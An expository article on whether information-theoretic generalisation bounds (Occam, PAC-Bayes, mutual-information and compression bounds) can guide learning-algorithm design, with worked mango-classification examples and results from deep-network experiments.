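# Can information-theoretic generalisation bounds guide the design of learning algorithms?

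## What does an information-theoretic generalisation bound claim?

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data it was not trained on. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. Information-theoretic bounds express this limit in terms of how strongly the model depends on its training data, measured with quantities from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages.

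*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) traces information-theoretic generalisation bounds to two research traditions that developed almost in parallel for years. Work on PAC-Bayes bounds began in the late 1990s, and work on mutual-information bounds grew rapidly from around 2016. Researchers in both traditions hope that if a theorem identifies the quantity that controls performance on new data, an engineer might build a better learning algorithm by keeping that quantity small. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) presents its bound partly as a guide to designing algorithms in this way.

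### The learning setting

A small example from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) is enough to define the terms. A shopper at the Groningen market wants to predict whether a mango is good from two features: its colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is a point in a square. A model is a rule that marks part of the square as "good", and the simplest kind divides the square with a straight line and marks one side as "good".

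The shopper has already tasted $n$ mangoes. Together they form the training data $S = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, where each example $Z_i$ consists of the two features and a label, good or bad. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and that future mangoes will come from $\mathcal{D}$ too. A learning algorithm takes $S$ and returns a model $W$, possibly with some randomness of its own. A loss $\ell(w, z)$ scores model $w$ on example $z$; here it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. Three quantities follow:

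- the empirical risk, $L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w, Z_i)$, which is the average loss on the training data;
- the population risk, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w, Z)]$, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from $\mathcal{D}$;
- the generalisation gap, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) - L_S(w)$.

Suppose the shopper has tasted 100 mangoes and the line misjudges 4 of them. The empirical risk is 4%. If the line would misjudge 10% of all mangoes from the same supply, the population risk is 10% and the gap is 6 percentage points. The shopper can compute only the 4%. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the gap, and adding that limit to the empirical risk gives an upper limit on the population risk. A model can have a small gap and still be poor. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin has an expected gap of zero but is wrong half the time.

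The guarantee depends on the assumption that the training data and new data come from the same distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of a medical classifier trained on records from people living at sea level. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen, so their records follow a different distribution and the guarantee does not cover them.

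Most practitioners assess generalisation by holding back some labelled examples and testing on those. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, point to two drawbacks. The test examples are no longer available for training, and once a designer adjusts the algorithm in response to the test score, it strictly needs a new test set.

### Bits, KL divergence and mutual information

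A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Ten such answers single out one item from a list of 1,024, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If some items are more likely than others, an ideal code uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an item of probability $p$, so more likely items get shorter codewords.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the price of using the wrong code. Suppose the code suits a distribution $P$, but the items actually follow a distribution $Q$. The expected number of extra bits is

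$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite when $Q$ can produce an item that has probability zero under $P$. In the bounds, the items are models. The prior $P$ is a reference distribution over models, which in the basic theorems must not depend on the training data. The posterior $Q$ is the distribution over models that training produces. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 candidate lines through the mango square. If training settles on one line, the divergence is 10 bits. If training picks at random among four equally good lines, the divergence is only $\log_2(1{,}024/4) = 8$ bits, because the posterior is less concentrated.

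Mutual information averages this cost over training sets:

$$I(S;W) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S} \,\|\, P_W)\big].$$

Here $P_{W|S}$ is the distribution of the model given the training data, and $P_W$ is that distribution averaged over all possible training data. Mutual information measures how much the trained model reveals about its training data. As *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes, this is the expected KL divergence when the prior is $P_W$; any other prior gives a value at least as large. Mutual information is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data and at most 10 bits for one that chooses among 1,024 lines. It is infinite for an algorithm that computes a continuous-valued model from the data without randomness. Most theorems use natural logarithms, which give mutual information in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

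### On average, or for the model in hand

Some bounds limit the expected gap, which is the average over training sets drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Others limit the gap with high probability. If the chosen failure probability $\delta$ is 5%, for example, the limit holds for at least 95% of training sets.

The difference matters because the shopper has only one training set and one line. Suppose an algorithm's gap is zero on 99 training sets out of 100 and 50 points on the remaining one. Its expected gap is half a point, but someone who drew the hundredth set would still face a gap of 50 points. Many expected bounds also concern the signed gap, so positive and negative gaps may cancel.

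One can convert an expected bound into a high-probability statement, at a cost. Xu and Raginsky show that, for losses between 0 and 1, the absolute gap stays within $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of examples reaches

$$n = \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

With 10 bits of mutual information, a tolerance of 10 points and $\delta = 5\%$, that comes to about 28,500 mangoes. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.5% raises this to roughly 278,000, because the mutual information is divided by $\delta$. A typical PAC-Bayes bound depends on $\delta$ only through $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the same reduction adds just 2.3 to the complexity term.

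A better proof will not always remove this limitation. Frey and colleagues study expected bounds that split the training data into blocks and measure the model's dependence on each block separately. They construct an example showing that, in general, these bounds have no comparable high-probability version. Even when the expected bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, no high-probability bound of similar form can both shrink faster than $1/\log n$ and depend on $\delta$ only logarithmically.

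High-probability bounds can also contain an average. A standard PAC-Bayes bound holds for most training sets, but it limits the average risk of models drawn at random from the posterior. A company usually deploys one fixed network. Hellström and colleagues call a bound "single-draw" if it covers one training set and one model drawn from the posterior. They consider these bounds arguably the most relevant in practice, though the theorems need stronger technical conditions.

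A bound of any of these types can be true but useless. It is vacuous if it adds nothing to what was already known, such as that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound for a deterministic algorithm with infinite mutual information is vacuous. An error bound of 60% on a task with two equally common classes is not formally vacuous but is still useless because random guessing has an expected error rate of 50%.

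### Why bounds on a whole class of models failed

In classical learning theory, the limit does not depend on which model the algorithm returns. It holds for every model in a class at once, a property known as uniform convergence, so it has to cover the worst one. The flexibility of a class is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible pattern of labels. Straight lines in the mango square have VC dimension 3. If a line fits nearly all of a set of far more than 3 mangoes, flexibility alone cannot explain the fit.

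The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, the adjustable weights. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) shows the consequence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 55,000 training images. A first layer of 72 units, each connected to all 784 pixels, already has more weights than there are training images, which is enough to make a VC bound vacuous. The networks in the paper's experiments had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

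These figures could be too pessimistic if training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in two standard image collections, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), with a random one, then trained the same networks with the same settings. The results below are percentages of correct answers without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, which are common ways to reduce overfitting.

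| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks memorised labels that had nothing to do with the images, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Test accuracy fell to chance. The networks also fitted images of random noise. The same paper proves that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ features. That is about 102,000 weights for the cropped CIFAR10 images, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

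A classical bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. On that distribution, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 90 points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. It therefore cannot guarantee an error below about 90% for the same network trained on true labels, whose test error is 14%. Counting only the models that training can reach does not help, because training reached models that memorised random labels. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one example changes. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

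The classical theorems still hold. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a guarantee that covers all distributions requires a class of finite capacity, but a model from a richer class may still do well on a particular distribution. The experiment shows that something other than the architecture must explain generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what an informative bound might use: margins (roughly, how decisively the model classifies its examples), the size of the weights, compression, priors, the geometry of the data, or the bias of the training algorithm.

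Information-theoretic bounds can depend on both the algorithm and the data. Dziugaite and Roy grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained a network with 600 hidden units on true and on random labels. The VC-dimension figure was 26 million both times, but the KL divergence from posterior to prior was 5,144 nats with true labels and 201,131 with random ones. The PAC-Bayes bound on the error was 16.1% with true labels, while the complexity term alone exceeded 100% with random labels.

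### Four jobs for a bound

A bound that passes this test might still be useful for some purposes and not others. Researchers want bounds to certify a single model, rank several, serve as a training objective, and explain why training works. Each purpose needs its own evidence.

A certificate is a numerical upper bound on the population risk of one trained model, valid with a stated probability and low enough to act on. Dziugaite and Roy computed certificates between 16% and 23% for six networks trained on true labels. These are loose, since the error on held-out images was near 3%.

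Ranking models by a bound depends only on the order of its values, so adding 50 points to every value would preserve the ranking but make the certificates worthless. Certificates can also be valid but useless for ranking, as when each of ten models has a certificate of 20%. Among the six MNIST networks, the one with the lowest measured error (3.2%) had the second-largest bound (20.1%), and the one with the smallest bound (16.1%) had an error of 3.4%. Such a small difference in error is close to noise on 10,000 test images, so these six networks are weak evidence about ranking in general, but they do show that valid certificates need not come in a helpful order.

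As a training objective, a bound must push the weights in a useful direction without serious drawbacks. In the MNIST results, ordinary training gave the 600-unit network a test error of 1.8%, while optimising the bound gave a randomised version with a better guarantee but a test error of 3.4%. Conversely, a penalty derived from a bound may improve a model because it adds noise or steadies the optimisation, which would do little to confirm the theory.

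Explanation is the hardest of the four to establish. Dziugaite and Roy argue that a bound must be non-vacuous to explain anything, which seems right. Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that this is enough. A PAC-Bayes bound based on compression is tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. The bound does not explain why real data should permit such models, which is a question about the learning problem.

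## How does a codebook argument bound a model's error?

The simplest information-theoretic bound treats a trained model as an entry in a codebook, which lists the allowed models and gives each a binary codeword. The codebook must be fixed before anyone sees the data. If training then produces a model with a short codeword, the generalisation gap is probably small. This result is called the Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

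### From one model to a whole codebook

Start with a single model $w$, chosen before the data arrive. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average loss on $n$ independent examples falls far below its expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) - L_S(w) > \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side equals 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.012. So with 95% probability the gap is at most 1.2 points.

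The guarantee fails if someone picks the model after seeing the data. Suppose there are 1,024 rules for judging mangoes, and each guesses by tossing its own fair coin. On ten mangoes, any one rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting every label right, but the chance that at least one rule gets them all right is about 63%. A shopper who keeps the best scorer will often end up with a rule that has an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of 50%.

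The remedy is to divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the models in advance. A model whose codeword has $L(w)$ bits gets the share $\delta\, 2^{-L(w)}$, so models with shorter codewords get larger shares. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives each model its own limit on the gap. By the union bound, the chance that any model exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares.

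That sum must not exceed $\delta$, which is where Kraft's inequality comes in. It applies to codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends:

$$\sum_w 2^{-L(w)} \le 1.$$

The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, give $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \frac18 = 1$. To see why the inequality holds, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The sequence starts with a particular $L$-bit codeword with probability $2^{-L}$. It can start with at most one codeword from the list, so these probabilities cannot add to more than 1.

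Putting the steps together, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the codebook satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) \le L_S(w) + \sqrt{\frac{L(w)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A model that makes no training errors has a faster bound. If its population risk is above $\varepsilon$, it classifies all $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The same division of $\delta$ then gives

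$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) \le \frac{L(w)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) divides $\delta$ in the same way but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a relative Chernoff bound, which is tighter when the risk is small. This helps with models that make a few training errors. For a 100-bit model with 4% training error on 10,000 examples, the Hoeffding version bounds the population risk at 10.0% and McAllester's version at 7.2%.

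### How many bits can a model have?

The limits below are for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Codeword length (bits) | Limit on the gap (points) | Limit on the risk with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 18.7 | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 69.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 589 | over 6,900% |

The bound in the last row is vacuous. If we ignore the small contribution from $\delta$, the square-root term is below 1 only when $L/n < 2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9 bits per training example. To keep the term below 50 percentage points, the error rate of a coin toss, the description can use at most 0.72 bits per example. To limit the gap to 10 points, it can use only 0.029 bits per example, or about 284 bits in total for 10,000 examples once $\delta$ is included.

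Writing down a neural network's weights without compressing them takes far too many bits for a useful error bound. For the smallest of Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST networks, 32 bits per weight comes to 190 bits per training image, and even one bit per weight would come to 5.9 bits per image.

A code can be shorter if it exploits structure in the model. McAllester gives one for rules in which most weights are zero. It records the number of non-zero weights, then the position and value of each. With 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, listing every weight takes 8,000 bits and limits the gap to 53 points. If only five weights are non-zero, the sparse code takes about 100 bits and limits the gap to 6 points. The five can be chosen during training because the code covers every possible choice in advance.

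The bound also works on random labels, where the classical bounds failed. By Kraft's inequality, at most $2^k$ models can have codewords of $k$ bits or fewer, and each matches $n$ random yes-or-no labels with probability $2^{-n}$. For 10,000 labels, the chance that some model with a codeword of up to 9,980 bits matches them all is below one in a million. A network that memorises the labels therefore almost certainly needs a codeword of close to one bit per example, and at that length neither formula guarantees an error below 50%.

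### What must be fixed in advance

The derivation assumes nothing about the training algorithm. The bound holds for every model in the codebook at once, so it covers the chosen model whether it came from gradient descent, exhaustive search or a guess. The code doesn't have to reflect how the world works either, as McAllester assumes no relationship between the learner's preference for some rules and the distribution of the data. With a poorly chosen code, the bound is loose but still valid.

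The engineer must fix the code before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise, the engineer could train a network and then assign it the one-bit codeword 0. The formula would give a gap of at most 1.4 points on 10,000 examples, even if the network had memorised random labels. Trying several codes and reporting only the best result is a milder form of the same mistake. To choose among several codes validly, the engineer can list them beforehand and add the bits needed to name the chosen one, which is 4 bits for 16 codes.

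Anything the decoder has before the data arrive does not count towards the length of the codeword. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, call such material a "helper string". It might contain the random weights that training starts from, so that the codeword only has to describe how the weights changed. The decoding program can be any size, provided it contains nothing learned from the training examples.

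### Two-part codes

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, place the 1987 work of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth among the origins of this approach. Blumer and colleagues proved that an algorithm whose output rule is consistent with every training example generalises if the rule's length in bits, divided by the number of examples, shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

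Real data are often noisy, and a rule that fits every example may then have to be very long. A two-part code balances length against fit. The first part describes a model, and the second describes the data with the model's help. In Barron and Cover (1991), *Minimum complexity density estimation*, a model is a probability distribution $q$, under which the data take $\log_2(1/q(\text{data}))$ bits. The estimator chooses the $q$ with the smallest total length. Its performance depends on what the paper calls the index of resolvability, printed here as corrected in Barron and Cover's erratum of the same year:

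$$R_n(p) = \min_q \left[\frac{L(q)}{n} + D(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution, which need not be in the codebook, and $D$ is the KL divergence. With little data, the minimum occurs at a rough approximation with a short codeword. As $n$ grows, it moves to more accurate approximations with longer codewords. *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2008) restates the main result, that the index also bounds the estimator's statistical risk, measured by a divergence closely related to the Hellinger distance.

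This result is closer to a design rule than the Occam bound, because it applies to one procedure, minimising the total description length, and so gives an engineer a quantity to optimise. The Occam bound holds for any procedure and doesn't specify what to optimise.

Two-part codes also require choosing how precisely to record each parameter. A finer grid allows a better fit to the data but needs more bits. Barron and colleagues report that for smooth families of models, the best grid spacing is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes roughly $\frac12\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, or about 6.6 bits with $n = 10{,}000$ examples. The random error in the parameter estimate is typically also of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so further digits would mostly record noise.

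### Lossy codebooks

Quantisation rounds a model's parameters to a coarser grid. An engineer who deploys the quantised model can measure its training error and apply the Occam bound directly. A guarantee for the original model must also account for distortion, the change in loss that quantisation causes. If quantisation changes the loss on every possible example by at most $\eta$, the empirical and population risks each change by at most $\eta$, so the gap between them changes by at most $2\eta$.

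Suppose a model has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and the loss on any example changes by no more than the largest change in any parameter. Storing each parameter with $b$ bits moves it by at most $2^{-b}/2$, which adds at most $2^{-b}$ to the gap. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limits in percentage points are:

| Bits per parameter | Codeword term | Distortion term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
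| 4 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

The total is lowest at 8 bits. The calculation would fail for a loss that counts mistakes, since a tiny change in a parameter can turn a correct answer near the decision boundary into a wrong one. One way to avoid this is to require a margin between the correct class's score and the next best.

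Arora and colleagues used margins to apply the argument to deep networks. They looked for a compressed network whose outputs stay close to the original's on every training example. If the compressed network has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, its codeword takes $q\log_2 r$ bits. The compressed network's population error is then at most the share of training examples that the original classifies with less than a chosen margin, plus a term of order $\sqrt{q\log r/n}$.

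To explain why such compression might work, they injected noise into VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR10. Noise equal to 10% of a layer's input faded quickly as it passed through the later layers, which suggests that errors introduced by compression would fade too. They estimated that one late layer with 2.36 million weights needed only about 22,700 effective parameters. For an earlier layer with 590,000 weights, the estimate was 3.5 million, so the method did not compress that layer.

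These estimates omit constants, logarithms and the effect of depth. Even storing that earlier layer directly at one bit per weight would take nearly 12 bits for each of the 50,000 training images, well above the 2.9-bit threshold. The experiment helps identify which layers contain redundancy, but it does not give a usable guarantee on the error. The theorem also covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the framework to cover the original network.

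Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, connect lossy codebooks to mutual information. They define distortion as the difference between the generalisation gaps of the original and compressed models. Requiring it to be small in every training run would be too pessimistic, so they imagine many independent runs and encode all the resulting models together. Only the average distortion then has to stay below $\varepsilon$. If this joint code uses $R$ nats per model, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

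$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{R}{2n}} + \varepsilon.$$

With no distortion, one can take $R$ to be the mutual information $I(S;W)$, which recovers Xu and Raginsky's bound. Allowing some distortion can make $R$ finite when the mutual information is infinite. However, the smallest achievable $R$ depends on the training algorithm and the unknown data distribution, and Sefidgaran and colleagues describe it as generally intractable. The Occam bound, by contrast, requires only a trained model and its codeword. The high-probability version of Sefidgaran and colleagues' bound has a stronger condition, that the algorithm must remain compressible under every joint distribution of data and model within a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\delta)$ from the real one.

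*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) treats the training set as the codeword, choosing examples as encoding, and learning as decoding. It uses finite-blocklength analysis, which corrects the classical theory of very long messages for messages of limited length, to prove lower bounds on the error and on the number of examples a fixed algorithm needs, even when the examples are chosen as well as possible. One term in these bounds reflects overfitting, and another reflects a mismatch between the algorithm's built-in preferences and the task. The bounds could help show what an algorithm cannot achieve with a given amount of data, but they set no upper limit on a trained model's error.

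### Why a short code is not necessary

A short codeword is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap, given independent examples and a code fixed in advance. Suppose someone uses a million random bits as the weights of a network and only then collects 10,000 examples. The codebook formula gives a vacuous bound of 589 points, but because the weights don't depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model limits the gap to 1.2 points.

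The length of a model's description also depends on the code. Adding a million unused weights to a 100-bit rule changes none of its predictions, but it makes the description much longer under a code that lists every weight. A better code might recover the short description, but no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

A lossy codebook can also bound the error of a model that depends on the data and has no finite exact code. Suppose each example consists of $d$ independent normal values with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the algorithm returns the average of $n$ examples. The average takes continuous values, so its mutual information with the data is infinite. But it usually lies within about $\sigma_0\sqrt{d/n}$ of the true mean, so a codebook whose only entry is the true mean approximates it well. If moving the model changes the loss by at most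 $K$ times the distance moved, the expected generalisation gap is at most $2K\sigma_0\sqrt{d/n}$.

Sefidgaran and colleagues use squared distance in this example and obtain a limit of order $d/n$. Their condition is too strong as written, because if it holds for every pair of estimates, the loss must be constant. This can be shown by dividing the path between any two estimates into ever smaller steps. The version with ordinary distance avoids this problem and still shows that a finite exact code is unnecessary.

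In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse: for many classes of learning problems, if an efficient learning algorithm exists, then so does one that outputs short rules. A particular trained network may still have no short codeword. Many neighbouring settings of its weights may work equally well, and a code that singles out one of them uses bits on differences that hardly matter. Barron and colleagues note that averaging over models can save some of these bits, because one can always construct a mixture code that is shorter than any given two-part code.

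## How does a mixture distribution bound a model's error?

A two-part code names one entry in a codebook and ignores the others. A mixture code averages over all the entries, so it spends no bits on choosing between entries that do equally well. Suppose $P_1, \dots, P_K$ are distributions with weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that add up to 1. The mixture gives an item $x$ the probability $M(x) = \sum_k \pi_k P_k(x)$. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every $k$,

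$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{P_k(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi_k}.$$

With 16 equally weighted distributions, the mixture needs at most 4 bits more than the distribution that gives the item the highest probability, and nobody has to know in advance which one that is. A two-part code always uses 4 extra bits to identify the distribution. If all 16 distributions give the item a probability of 1/8, the two-part code takes 7 bits and the mixture takes 3.

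### From code length to prediction risk

Now let each $P_k$ be a model that assigns probabilities to examples, and let the mixture encode $n$ examples one after another. Its prediction for the next example is a weighted average of the models' predictions, and models that predicted the earlier examples well have gained weight. Call this prediction $M_i$ for the $i$th example. The code lengths of the successive examples add up to the code length of the whole sequence. If the examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, the expected excess length is therefore a sum of prediction risks, each measured by a KL divergence. Dividing by $n$ and applying the mixture inequality gives, in nats,

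$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,M_i)\big] \le \min_k\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P_k) + \frac{\ln(1/\pi_k)}{n}\right].$$

The right-hand side has the same form as Barron and Cover's index of resolvability, with $\ln(1/\pi_k)$ as the codeword length. Averaging the $n$ predictions gives a single predictor that satisfies the same bound, because KL divergence is convex.

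If a mixture gives equal weight to 1,024 models of a yes-or-no label, and one of them is exactly right, the mixture's total excess log loss over 10,000 examples is at most 10 bits, or about 0.0007 nats per example. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence. It implies that a classifier that picks the more probable label under the averaged prediction has an expected error at most 3.7 percentage points above the best possible.

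This guarantee covers only the averaged predictor. An engineer who trains a network by gradient descent gets a different posterior and needs a bound that applies to that posterior.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to any posterior. Its proof replaces an average over the posterior $Q$, which depends on the data, with an average over the prior $P$, which does not. Let $f$ be any function of the model. Multiply the prior weight of each model by $e^{f(w)}$ and rescale so that the weights add up to 1, and call the result $P_f$. Since KL divergence is never negative,

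$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_f) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Rearranging gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$.

Now set $f(w) = \lambda\,(L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) - L_S(w))$ for some positive number $\lambda$ chosen in advance. For a single fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the average of $e^{f(w)}$ over training sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$, by the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over models. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$ exceeds this limit by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

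$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_S] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The best $\lambda$ depends on the KL divergence, which nobody knows before training. In 2004, Maurer removed this difficulty by choosing a different $f$, at the price of a small extra term. For at least 8 examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_{\mathcal{D}}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[L_S] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

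If the posterior puts all its weight on one model $w$ with prior probability $2^{-L(w)}$, the KL divergence is $L(w)\ln 2$ and the formula becomes the Occam bound, apart from the extra $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term.

The limit on the gap can be much lower when many neighbouring weight settings work about equally well. Suppose training on 50,000 examples moves each of a million weights by 0.01 from its starting value. Storing one bit per weight would give an Occam limit of 263 points. If we instead add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight, and use the same noise around the starting values as the prior, each weight contributes $0.01^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 0.005$ nats, for a total of 5,000 nats. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is then 22 points. This guarantee covers the noisy network, so the engineer must also measure the empirical risk with the noise added. If the network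 fails under noise ten times larger than the movement of its weights, that risk will be high, and the bound on the model's error will be too, despite the low KL divergence.

An engineer who can't choose among 16 noise levels in advance can use an equal mixture of the 16 priors, which adds at most 2.8 nats to the 5,000.

Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the engineer can choose $Q$ after seeing the data, and can even search for the $Q$ that minimises the bound. Hellström and colleagues point out that single-draw bounds don't allow this, since they concern models drawn from one particular posterior. For a fixed $\lambda$, the minimising $Q$ weights each model in proportion to its prior probability times $e^{-\lambda L_S(w)}$. This is the Gibbs algorithm, which Xu and Raginsky derive by adding an information penalty to the empirical risk. The bound therefore yields a learning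 algorithm in this case, although sampling exactly from the Gibbs distribution is usually infeasible for a large network.

### The average posterior is the best prior

The KL term depends on the choice of prior, which raises the question of which prior makes it smallest on average over training sets. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence at $P_W$, the distribution of the model averaged over all training sets, gives

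$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\,\|\,P)\big] = I(S;W) + \mathrm{KL}(P_W\,\|\,P).$$

The last term is zero only when $P = P_W$, so the ideal prior is the mixture of the posteriors from all possible training sets. With this prior, only the mutual information between model and data remains. Engineers have to accept a larger value because $P_W$ depends on the unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

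With this prior, the Donsker–Varadhan argument bounds the expected gap. There is no failure probability, and $\lambda$ can take its best value because $I(S;W)$ is a fixed number. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L_{\mathcal{D}}(W) - L_S(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

Russo and Zou proved a bound of this kind in 2016 for a finite list of models. Their version uses the information between the chosen model and the list of all the models' empirical risks, which is never larger than $I(S;W)$. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinite classes and used $I(S;W)$ instead, which is often easier to evaluate. They also bounded the expected absolute gap, in which positive and negative gaps can't cancel. This bound adds $\ln 2$ to the information, which raises the limit from 1.9 to 2.0 points for 10 bits and 10,000 examples.

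A different change of measure gives a better high-probability statement. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, compare the probability of an event in the real training process with its probability $q$ when model and data are independent. One of their inequalities, which matches the best earlier result for KL divergence, limits the real probability to

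$$\frac{I(S;W) + \ln\big(1 + q\,(e^c - 1)\big)}{c} \quad\text{for any } c > 0.$$

With 10 bits of mutual information, about 8,000 examples are enough to keep the probability of a gap of more than 10 points below 5%, compared with the 28,500 that Xu and Raginsky's formula requires. Reducing the probability to 0.5% still takes about ten times as many examples.

Mutual information can be infinite even when the gap is small, as in the earlier example of an algorithm that returns the average of $n$ normal values. One remedy is to measure the dependence on each training example separately. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) reviews this individual-sample bound, which for losses between 0 and 1 is the average of $\sqrt{I(W;Z_i)/2}$ over the examples. When the algorithm averages one-dimensional normal data, $I(W;Z_i)$ is only $\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$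 nats for each example. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the expected gap is about half a percentage point, although $I(S;W)$ is infinite.

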